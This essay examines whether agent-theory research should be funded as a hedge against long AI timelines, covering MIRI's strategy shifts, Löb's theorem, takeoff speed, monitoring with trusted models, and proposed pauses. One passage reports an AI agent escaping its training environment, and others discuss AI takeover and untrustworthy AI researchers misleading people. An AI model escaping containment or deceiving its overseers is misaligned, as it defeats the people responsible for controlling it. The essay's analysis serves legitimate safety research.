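# Foundational agent theory as a hedge against long AI timelines

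## What agent theory is and why the arrival date of AI matters to it

Agent theory is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason. It covers how something with goals should choose between actions, form beliefs with limited time to think, and plan in a world that it is itself part of. Many of its researchers call it agent foundations. They hope it will help people align advanced AI, which means getting the AI to pursue the aims its makers intend even when it is far more capable than they are. Much of the work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that made agent theory its main focus in 2013. MIRI has since moved away from it, largely because its leaders thought too little time was left before advanced AI would arrive.

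Agent theory advances at about the speed of pure mathematics, so its usefulness depends on when transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of science or by being able to take over if misaligned. A theory that needs twenty years of work will be of little direct use if such AI arrives in three years, but could matter a great deal if it arrives in forty. People who agree about the mathematics can therefore disagree about funding it because they expect transformative AI at different times.

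### Three problems

Most standard models of rational choice put the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what this leaves out. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is too small to store a full model of it, her own choice is one of the facts about it, and she is made of parts that can change or work against each other. Theorists understand agents like Alexei fairly well but have no comparable account of agents like Emmy, and every real AI system is in her position.

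A program that reasons about its own actions can choose badly even in a simple case. Suppose a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only money counts. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what its actions lead to. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0." If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, and the program did not take the $10. A proof of P would thus make P true, and the program can prove this. Löb's theorem (1955) says that if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. So a program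 that searches for long enough finds a proof of P and takes the $5. More computation does not fix the mistake. The problem comes from asking what would happen if the program took an action it can prove it will not take. Ordinary probability does not solve this, because conditioning on an action of probability zero means dividing by zero.

The second problem concerns unproved mathematics. Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at one in ten. This breaks the laws of probability, which require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) partly solves this problem by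 treating probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner counts as good if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits at the reasoner's prices. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard and proves that it learns to assign about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, provided the digits are hard to predict. The paper also calls its account "ultimately impractical", since the algorithm wastes computing power and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

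The third problem is how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. An agent that could predict each of the successor's decisions would not need the successor, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why this is hard. To approve one action, an agent only has to check one judgement, but to hand over control, it has to vouch in advance for every judgement the successor might make. It cannot do this even for its own reasoning, because by Löb's theorem, a system that asserted of every sentence "if I can prove it, it is true" could prove every sentence, including false ones. Trust without reasons also fails, as Demski and Garrabrant show with agents that trust their future selves for no reason and put off a task for ever because they can always do it later. Existing positive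 results cover only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as those that aim for a good-enough threshold.

This work does not look much like engineering, and MIRI never claimed that it did. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, who then led the institute, described the goal as "deconfusion", meaning that people could think about alignment without talking nonsense. He borrowed a comparison from MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined a civilisation trying to land on the Moon before it had calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Newton's laws do not contain a rocket design, but a rocket designer would struggle without them.

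The third problem has the clearest connection to real systems. Suppose a company lets its current AI model do much of the work of designing the next one. Engineers can test the new model in the situations they think of, but they would also like to know whether and under what conditions a property such as accepting human correction carries over from one generation to the next. *Understanding Trust*, a Manifund funding proposal, lists finding those conditions among its motives, along with finding when people can justifiably trust AI systems. No one has proved a theorem that gives such conditions for a system of practical interest.

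Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from 2015, is a modest example of what a result in agent theory might look like. It is a rule that limits how hard an agent optimises. The agent starts with a set of actions that are safe on average and chooses at random from the best-looking fraction f of them. If the average error in judging the actions is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With c at 0.1, choosing from the top tenth caps the overestimate at 1, and choosing from the top hundredth caps it at 10. The bound is exact and easy to use, but someone still has to supply the safe set and the value of c. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that nothing in particular would lead a quantilizer to build successors that are quantilizers too.

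### How time became the main objection

An arrival distribution gives a probability for each possible date of transformative AI, though forecasters often talk as if there were a single date. The late dates are much of the reason to do slow research. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how long it would take to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. The median answer was 9 years and the mean 14.6. Most answers were under ten years and one was 52. These are different people's guesses, not quite one person's distribution, but the shape is typical, with a cluster of early dates and a long tail. Payoff lag is the time between starting a line of research and having results that someone can use. Planning for the median alone would mean dropping all research with a payoff lag above nine years, even though AGI might arrive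 much later.

Near-term alignment work, meaning empirical safety research on present AI systems, has a much shorter lag. It includes evaluations, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), monitoring and training methods. The speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, matters as well as the arrival date. A takeoff is slow if it takes years and fast if it takes months or less. In a slow takeoff, research that is unfinished when the first powerful systems arrive may still be ready in time for later ones.

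When MIRI (2013) announced its turn to mathematics, it argued that more public outreach might add little, that good strategic research was hard to buy, and that mathematicians would work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they cared about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one of MIRI's draft results within hours of its posting. MIRI's reasons for taking up agent theory did not include when AI might arrive.

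Four years later, the expected arrival date of AI became a factor in MIRI's research plans. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that senior staff had come to think early AGI was more likely than they had thought before, though their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035. MIRI then put its main effort into new, engineering-heavy research, building software to test ideas and looking for a replacement for the training methods behind modern machine learning, while continuing its work on agent theory. Part of the new research's appeal was that it could move faster, because ordinary good engineers could contribute, while the theory needed a rare kind of mathematician.

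In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the new push, a faster programme meant to produce results before advanced AI arrived, had "largely failed". He could not tell whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying ideas, but he and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly to finish in time. Soares was writing off this programme rather than agent theory as a whole, although people sometimes cite his report as the moment agent theory failed.

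In January 2024 MIRI (2024) put policy and communications ahead of research. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt work on smarter-than-human AI. The team working on agent theory left that June. MIRI (2024) explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes", but it praised the team's work. By December MIRI (2024) was describing all alignment research, including its own, as far too slow. A year later MIRI (2025), with spending of about $7.1 million, still supported a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. *The Problem* (2024) says MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

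MIRI knew the work better than anyone and had every incentive to keep believing in it, so its loss of faith deserves weight as evidence against the theory. But MIRI did not estimate in any of these announcements how long the theory would need. Its judgement was also as much about difficulty as about dates, since Soares and Yudkowsky had come to think that people should not attempt alignment at all at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to raise it. MIRI's doubts that alignment research would succeed were also conditional on policy failing to give the field more time, which MIRI's own strategy aimed to secure.

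A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) objected that a pause is worth having only because of what people do with it, and asked why MIRI would not sponsor research on the problems it thought needed solving. Someone at MIRI replied that they were glad this particular research existed, but that the leadership did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it. Another objection, in response to MIRI's January announcement, was that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that conceptual progress is often hard to see until it arrives, as with Newton or Einstein. That is a fair point, although many people who pursue unusual ideas never make that kind of progress.

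### Manheim's reply

After Yudkowsky said that timelines were too short for agent theory to have much effect, the AI safety researcher David Manheim replied in 2023 that this conclusion was premature at best. He argued that arrival dates are uncertain, and that the claim that safety needs a full technical solution within years assumes that policy and governance will fail. Short timelines also make every approach less likely to work, not only agent theory. And if people keep the first human-level systems in check through oversight and limited deployment, these measures might work for a decade or two, after which much more capable systems would need something better.

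He gave reasons for funding the theory that do not depend on when AI arrives. Much current safety research on machine learning investigates problems that theorists identified years earlier. Language-model safety was no longer badly short of money, and people suited to the mathematics are often not suited to deep learning, so funding the theory need not deprive language-model work of money or people. He also rated the theory among the safety work least likely to speed up AI development. One reader was less sure, having kept several ideas private for over a year because they seemed useful for building more capable AI.

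Manheim conceded that he did not expect the theory to lead directly to safety within a few years, and that it would be foolish to short-change work critical to the coming decade. His argument still supports some funding for the theory. He did not estimate the chance that AI arrives late or how long the theory needs, and his point about money describes 2023. His argument shows that MIRI's conclusion does not follow from short timelines alone, but leaves open whether the right budget is large or tiny.

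### A hedge is different from a bet on late arrival

The simplest form of the argument treats agent theory as a hedge. In finance, a hedge is an investment that gains value when the rest of the portfolio loses it. For example, an airline's costs go up when fuel prices rise, so it buys contracts that pay out when they do. The airline doesn't have to expect a rise to do this. If prices fall, it loses money on the contracts but saves on fuel, and it treats the loss as the cost of protection.

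Agent theory hedges a main bet on near-term alignment work if it proves useful where that work fails or does not apply, for instance because AI arrives late and is built quite differently from today's systems. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a grant-maker's note on a $25,000 gift to a group that mainly supports basic research, argues that some of the research had a low chance of proving useful but might be critical if other plans failed or if there was more time before AGI than the donor expected.

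If transformative AI arrives in three years and near-term work fails, an unfinished agent theory fails too, so it is not a hedge in that case. It hedges only against failures of near-term work that leave time to finish the theory, or in which half-finished ideas are already useful.

The comparison with finance is also imperfect because an airline values steady profits, while a funder who wants the best possible chance of a good outcome gains nothing from steadiness itself. For that funder, the case for agent theory depends on its marginal value, meaning the benefit of the next dollar or researcher. Suppose, for illustration, that late arrival has a probability of 20%. The next dollar for near-term work does 1 unit of good if AI arrives early and 0.1 if it arrives late, for an expected value of 0.82. The next dollar for agent theory does nothing if AI arrives early and 5 units of good if it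 arrives late, for an expected value of 1.0. Agent theory is then the better use of the dollar, even though late arrival is unlikely. If it did only 3 units of good after a late arrival, its expected value would fall to 0.6, and near-term work would be the better use.

Unlike a hedge, a bet on late arrival makes sense only for someone who thinks late dates are likelier than other people suppose, and it looks foolish if AI comes early. A hedger can accept MIRI's median of nine years and still fund agent theory, provided that a much later arrival is likely enough and the theory would be valuable enough in that case. Someone who is certain that AI will arrive within five years has no reason based on timing to fund the theory.

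Turning the argument into a budget takes a series of estimates, each of which relies on the ones before it:

1. The futures in which agent theory would improve the outcome.
2. The probability of those futures, which depends on the arrival distribution and on the speed of takeoff.
3. The payoff lag, and how long results stay useful once they exist.
4. The leverage of work in each future, which is how much a unit of work improves the outcome given that this future happens. It depends on the success curve, the relation between how much preparation people have done and the chance that the transition to advanced AI goes well. An extra researcher achieves most where the curve is steep.
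5. The share, the fraction of alignment money or researchers that should go to agent theory.
6. The share it gets at present, since a good case for 5% is a case for cuts if the theory already has 10%.
7. Whether to spend the money now or keep it until some of these estimates are better.

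## Identifying the futures in which agent theory would pay off

Agent theory improves the outcome only if researchers finish enough of it in time, someone who controls a powerful AI system applies it, and the less demanding methods of near-term alignment work fall short. A long, calm period gives theorists time to finish, but it also gives engineers time to make the less demanding methods work. Much of the disagreement about when the theory would matter comes from this conflict.

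Four futures come up most often in the argument. They can overlap. For example, a government might impose a pause during a slow takeoff, and AI systems might take over the theoretical work during a pause.

| Future | What the theory would do | Who would use it | What could make it useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls and transformative AI comes late | Supply principles for designing a reliable agent from the start | The designers of whatever kind of AI comes after today's | Theorists work for decades without testing their ideas on anything real, or the new kind of AI turns out to be easy to align by experiment |
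| Governments or companies pause or limit development | Help people judge alignment research that AI systems produce, and decide when it is safe to resume | Government evaluators and company safety teams | The pause lasts months, or the rules for ending it ask only for tests and monitoring |
| Takeoff is slow | Give assurance about later systems that people can no longer check directly | AI companies, as they move from one model to the next | Near-term methods keep working and companies see no reason to switch |
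| AI arrives soon and AI systems finish the theory | Give AI researchers problems, definitions and partial results to start from | Whoever directs the AI researchers | Nobody assigns the work, the AI researchers are not trustworthy, or the starting ideas are wrong |

The kind of theory worth having differs between these futures. Principles for designing an agent have to be nearly complete before anyone can build on them, but notes for AI researchers can have many gaps, as long as they are clear and point in a useful direction.

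### Kidd's grant and his critic

Ryan Kidd made the $25,000 grant to PIBBSS in September 2024. Kidd helps run MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and explained his reasons on Manifund, a site where donors discuss their grants in public. He wanted "blue sky" research as a hedge in case other plans failed. People might not manage to build an AI system good enough to do alignment research for them, or there might be a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas while its good behaviour does not.

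Kidd thought a roughly even mix of basic and applied research, like the one MATS supports, was the better strategy if considered alone. But AI companies already did a lot of applied work, so a group that backed unusual ideas filled a gap. He admitted he did not know how to evaluate such speculative research and would rather rely on PIBBSS for that.

A critic replied that these bad cases would not make the theory useful. In his view a slow takeoff makes alignment much easier, and all the prominent approaches depend on getting one. He expected companies to "just blast ahead" with the easier methods even if plenty of good agent theory were available. People would probably be fine if takeoff was slow and would die if it was fast, and the theory would go unused in both cases. He allowed for two exceptions but thought them unlikely. Theorists might find a method so good that companies would switch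 to it even in a slow takeoff, or researchers might learn to recognise a fast takeoff early, with evidence strong enough to make companies stop.

Kidd answered that the speed of takeoff mattered less to his decision than the time left before AGI. He thought the theory would be most useful in two situations. One was an "AGI winter", a long stall that would leave time to design highly reliable agents. In the other, people would build AI systems that can do alignment research, put a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and use those systems to work out how to align it. The critic agreed that both were better cases than the one he had pictured. He found the moratorium more persuasive and said that the winter "still has a problem", but did not explain it.

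### A long stall

AI progress might stall because the current approach, training very large models on human text, reaches its limits. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI systems take over all AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2035 world, there may have been a brief AI winter after current methods ran out. The AI that eventually arrives could then be of a different kind, in which case near-term alignment work would have studied the wrong systems.

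Today's models learn much about human values from the text they read, which makes it easier to train them to act on those values. An AI that learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would have no such head start. Forethought gives this as a reason why AI arriving early may be safer than it looks, though it still expects the risk of an AI takeover to be lower if AI comes late. The possibility of AI that isn't trained on human text favors agent theory, because a general theory of agents does not assume that kind of training.

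A stall would also limit what near-term researchers could do with the extra years, because they study existing systems. After a decade without a new kind of system, they would know the old kind very well, and another year of studying it would teach them little about its successor. Theorists would be less limited, because they can work before the successor exists.

This freedom leaves them without tests. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and had stepped down from leading it a few months earlier, answered Kidd that she had seen many theoretical ideas that felt compelling and led to nothing useful, and that theorists with nothing real to check against had trouble telling what to work on next or whether they were making progress. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, said he preferred quick tests on current AI systems to the classic order of philosophy, then mathematics, then engineering.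 Another commenter, Adam Scholl, found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon describing their work that way. Teixeira replied that he would be surprised if Carnot or Shannon had gained nothing from the industry of their day.

Carnot studied steam engines, but his result covers every possible heat engine, including kinds that nobody had built. He needed a real machine to think about, but not the final one. In a long stall in AI progress, theorists would have language models to think about, and might likewise find results that apply to systems not yet built. If they ignored those models, twenty years of work could produce little more than five.

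### Time before arrival and time during takeoff

The critic's argument is about takeoff, and Kidd's winter is about arrival. These are separate stretches of time. Let A be the number of years until transformative AI arrives, T the number of years that takeoff lasts, and L the payoff lag of the theory. Work that starts today is ready before the end of takeoff if

L ≤ A + T.

Theorists can work both before human-level AI arrives and during the takeoff that follows. Near-term methods depend much more on the length of the takeoff, T, because engineers can only test them on powerful systems once such systems exist. Suppose AI arrives in 25 years and then goes from human level to far beyond it in three months. Theorists would have had 25 years to work, while engineers would have had only three months with the most important systems. A late arrival followed by a fast takeoff is therefore the best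 case for agent theory, and the critic's argument does not apply to it. The critic is right about an early arrival with a slow takeoff, where theorists gain a few years but people need the theory least.

Forethought explains why fast takeoffs weaken near-term methods. Most workable plans for preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted AI models to keep stronger ones in check. These models supply training signals, monitor the stronger models' behaviour, secure important computer systems and help with alignment research. If abilities jump quickly, the trusted models fall too far behind to do this, and human institutions have less time to react.

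How much the late-and-fast case is worth depends on how often late arrival and fast takeoff go together. Forethought gives two reasons to think they usually do not. First, AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, improving chip designs and expanding chip production. Improving software takes much less time than building factories, and the faster processes are likely to be automated earlier. An early takeoff would therefore run mostly on software and move quickly, while a late one is more likely to depend on chip production. Second, if each step up in intelligence is difficult, expensive or slow, AI will take longer both to arrive and to move past human ability once it has.

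The critic's argument is stronger than he made it. Late arrival makes slow takeoff more likely, and slow takeoff makes near-term methods more likely to work, so some of the extra time theorists gain from a late arrival falls in worlds that do not need their work.

Some invented numbers help to judge how large this effect is. Suppose near-term methods fail in half of all fast takeoffs and in a tenth of slow ones. Suppose also that 30% of early arrivals lead to a slow takeoff, against 70% of late ones. The chance that near-term methods fail is then

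- after an early arrival, 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38;
- after a late arrival, 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22.

If arrival date had no bearing on takeoff speed, the figure for late arrivals would also be 0.38. The link removes about two fifths of the failures that agent theory could help with, which is a serious reduction. Roughly two thirds of the remaining failures come from late arrivals with fast takeoffs, where theorists have had the most time and engineers the least. The value would fall to zero only if every late arrival led to a slow takeoff and near-term methods worked in all of them. The critic himself said that he was uncertain about takeoff speed, and that uncertainty was the correct position on current evidence.

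These numbers also leave out the possibility that AI will be of a different kind if it arrives late. That would raise the failure rate after a late arrival, whatever the speed.

In a slow takeoff, agent theory could still have a use of its own near the end, once AI outgrows the oversight that Manheim thought might keep human-level systems in check for a decade or two. The theory would have to be ready by then, and companies that had succeeded for years with simpler methods would have to see that those methods were about to stop working, which is a lot to expect of companies in a race. Slow takeoff on its own is the least favorable of the four futures for the theory.

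### A pause that people choose

In Kidd's moratorium, AI systems can already do research when development stops. They would write most of the theory, and human theorists would judge whether it was any good. Someone who has spent years studying why a proof-searching program takes the $5 instead of the $10 is well placed to notice that an AI system's elegant new decision theory has the same fault.

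The critic called this probably the most persuasive argument for agent theory, but he could not tell how far such judgement would extend. Some research is mostly labour, with many steps that use familiar concepts, and a trained person can check it piece by piece. Other research builds new concepts on one another, and a human judge may be lost two or three levels above the concepts people have already worked out. If aligning superintelligence needs ten levels, today's theorists could vouch for little more than the lowest ones. He thought it very hard to find out how far human judgement would extend, and he hesitated to bet on it.

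Whether anyone will pause AI development is a political question, and the politics changed in 2026. OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had argued against stopping in *Governance of superintelligence*, writing that preventing superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would take something like a global surveillance regime, which still might not work. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose 2025 report had predicted dire outcomes, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, though its researchers did not think people could prevent it altogether (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build a plan for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

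In September an AI agent escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it, and OpenAI says it then paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

On 23 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for limits across the industry, with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies should agree on limits to how far superintelligence exceeds people, and the limits should change as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each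 threshold, a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

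The strongest proposal in the US Congress is the SAFE AI Act. Its three sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rivals, the MONITOR Act, under which companies would need approval to release an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. Only the SAFE draft deals directly with the pace of development. It would let a US government testing centre hold companies to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on the resources they put into building them. The centre could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The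 Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. One of the sponsors is a Republican, and neither rival bill has a Republican backer.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly called for global governance of AI, which might include a pause. No strict AI treaty exists, but some researchers have drafted one that the United States and China would lead. It would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips to check compliance and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence.

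These proposals would help agent theory to very different degrees. A delay until 2040 would give theorists about fourteen years whatever happened in the meantime. A limit that companies can pass by proving their safeguards work lasts only until they prove it, so its effect depends on what counts as proof. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so a company trying to pass it would hire monitoring researchers. It would have a reason to hire theorists only at a later threshold, where monitoring and tests could no longer show that its safeguards work. The SAFE draft's limits on growth would mostly lengthen takeoff, which would help near-term methods at least as much as theory. Its oversight rules might help theorists more, because if the law requires people to stay involved in AI research, someone has to be able to judge the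 alignment research that AI systems produce.

If AI comes late because each step is hard, the steps after arrival will probably be hard too, so takeoff will probably be slow. This doesn't follow if AI comes late because governments paused it. The steps may be as easy as ever, and better chips and unused ideas may have accumulated in the meantime, so development could move very quickly once the ban ends. The two-fifths discount for late arrival would then be too large for a pause, and a pause that ends badly could lead to the late arrival and fast takeoff in which the theory is worth most.

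### AI systems that finish the theory

All the futures above give people more time. Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025) that agent theory could matter even without that extra time. Once AI systems can do alignment research, someone will have to tell them what to work on. Researchers can only hand over directions they understand well enough to describe, and work done now gives them more such directions. Even a hopelessly incomplete research programme can serve as a prompt. Without one, people would depend more on the AI's own judgement about what matters.

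On this view, it is reasonable to work on something that human researchers could not make practical for decades. Nesov said that the argument does not need a significant chance of a late takeoff, and that it supports agent theory more than interpretability or monitoring, which could be useful soon anyway. If he is right, agent theory is not really a bet on late arrival, and MIRI's reason for giving up on it is much weaker.

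In one of several critical replies to Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic agreed with much of the argument but pointed out that AI systems will only pursue a direction if somebody assigns it to them. The leaders of AI companies, he added, will probably not assign research they do not respect. He therefore thought theorists should put more effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. He also wanted them to get into a position to supervise AI systems that do research, since companies may for a time want human experts to manage large numbers of them.

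John Wentworth, who works on agent theory, thought company leaders would matter little. He argued that no company stayed far ahead of the others, and that as long as one of them sold access to a nearly top-level model, outsiders could use it for whatever research they liked. Theorists should therefore learn to use AI for research well. Teixeira answered that companies control the computing power and would keep most of it for their own projects once AI could automate research. Because alignment has to keep pace with AI abilities, Teixeira argued, a small outside effort that finished later would not help. Wentworth doubted that alignment research would be short of computing power. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models once those became too useful for cyberattacks, and that when progress is fast, a 90-day lead could mean a very large gap in ability.

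Ruthenis's concern looks more realistic after OpenAI's September pause, since a company that stops testing its best models because one of them escaped is unlikely to rent them to the public. Wentworth may still be right about theory in particular, because mathematical work needs far less computing power than training a new model, and a slightly older model may be good enough.

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, made the most damaging reply. He granted that a half-finished paper on decision theory would be better for an AI researcher than nothing, but thought short timelines cut the value of such work by "probably a factor of 10". Time spent on theory is also time not spent on existing AI systems or policy. Nobody knows whether current agent theory is heading in the right direction, and if it isn't, AI researchers who start from it could entrench the mistake. He suggested giving them less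 material of higher quality, perhaps about method and how to check results. He also suspected motivated reasoning, because theorists have an interest in an argument that keeps their work relevant under short timelines. That is a fair reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Several commenters questioned whether people could trust the AI systems that would finish the theory, since the alignment of those systems is in doubt. One argued that human researchers should keep any work that is hard to explain or judge, because people should trust the good faith of AI systems less than that of humans. So the most useful things to prepare would be a way to check an approach before handing it to AI systems, and evidence about whether it could work.

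#### What AI can already do

The argument depends on AI systems being able to do theory, which they can already do in mathematics. Experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems have since proved results that professional mathematicians had left open.

Agent theory needs theorems, so AI's ability to prove them helps. AI systems will work on any clearly stated problem, as MIRI once hoped mathematicians would. But Olympiad problems and open conjectures have exact statements, so a proof can be checked, while much of agent theory has no exact statement yet. Nobody can ask a theorem prover what would have happened if the program had taken the $10, because the difficulty is saying what that question means. In *Logical Induction*, too, the hardest step was arguably finding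 the right standard for a good reasoner. Once that standard is written down, proving that an algorithm meets it is the kind of task AI now excels at.

A proof checker also cannot help with the choice of definitions. It confirms only that a result follows from them, so it would accept a valid theorem about trustworthy successors even if the definition of "trustworthy" was flawed. An untrustworthy AI researcher would have the most opportunity to mislead people when choosing definitions, and an honest one could easily get them wrong.

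Before a theory has clearly defined problems, someone has to choose a research question and notice which results matter. Proof checkers can't test that work, so AI's record of proving theorems is poor evidence that AI can do it.

Much of the argument about Nesov's post depends on how well AI can come up with its own ideas. If AIs doing research mostly reuse the ideas they find, it matters a great deal which ideas people have written down, and without agent theory the AIs would probably build on whatever else was there. They would also spread wrong ideas, as Charbel-Raphaël feared. Human theorists would then matter most for judging ideas, the role Kidd gave them in a moratorium.

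Nesov's argument is strongest while AI systems can carry a line of research forward but cannot reliably choose a good one, since less able systems could not finish the theory and more able ones would not need human notes. Jurkovic thought there might be such a period, in which AI agents would be very good at carrying out research but not at managing it. It is hard to say how long it would last, because AI today has many abilities it lacked in 2025. If AI learns to choose good definitions soon after it learns to prove hard theorems, human notes will have been useful only briefly.

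### How far the theory is a bet on late arrival

The worked example in the previous section gave agent theory no value if AI arrives early. Nesov's argument implies that it has some, and Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten gives a sceptic's idea of how much. In that example, late arrival had a probability of 20%, and a dollar of theory did 5 units of good if AI arrived late. Suppose it also does a tenth of that, 0.5 units, if AI arrives early. Its expected value then rises from 1.0 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4, against 0.82 for near-term work. In the less favourable version, where theory did only 3 units of good after a late arrival, its expected value was 0.6, below that of near-term work. Adding a tenth of the value in early futures raises it to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.84, slightly above near-term work.

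By the same calculation, the case for theory still depends on late arrival. If theory yields 5 units after a late arrival and nothing after an early one, it beats near-term work once the probability of late arrival is above about 17%. An extra 0.5 units after an early arrival lowers that threshold to about 9%. Someone certain that AI will arrive early gets 0.5 units from a dollar of theory and 1 from a dollar of near-term work, so they should choose near-term work. Nesov's argument gives them a reason to choose theory only if unfinished theory is worth more to AI researchers than near-term work is worth to everyone else, and nobody has shown that.

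Agent theory is therefore still mainly a bet on delay, but the delay could come from either a stall in AI progress or an agreed pause. A funder who doubts that progress will stall can still back the theory because of the chance of a long pause, which is a judgement about politics. The chance that AI systems will finish the work adds a smaller amount of expected value, which does not depend on when advanced AI arrives.

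AI can increasingly supply long proofs, so if it may take over agent theory research within a few years, theorists would do better to state open problems exactly, record which definitions failed and why, and explain how to recognise a good answer. Most of this work would also help human theorists if AI came late, so a funder can support it without knowing when AI will arrive.

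## Choosing a probability distribution for the arrival of AI

A funder who bets on delay needs to know how likely delay is, and a single predicted year doesn't tell them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, and many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was the year they thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is later than the most likely year because AI can't arrive in the past but could arrive at almost any time in the future, so the probabilities peak early and trail off slowly.

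The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* for planning with the whole distribution. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led *AI 2027* and one of the best-known believers in early arrival. In March 2026 Kokotajlo's distribution for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance at each end, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% in all later terms. A plan that worked only in the next term, the most likely one, would have had about a two in three chance of failing.

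Ord's own distribution, which is for transformative AI, is broader. His markers for such AI are a doubled pace of science and the ability to take over if misaligned. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years.

He argues that everyone's distribution should be broad for two reasons. First, well-informed people disagree a great deal, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that the others are almost certainly wrong. Second, most of these people are very unsure. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same shape and overlapped heavily. In a set of forecasts published that year, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Surveys of thousands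 of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave intervals that ran from years to centuries, and the forecast dates moved about 30% closer between the two surveys.

### What has changed since March

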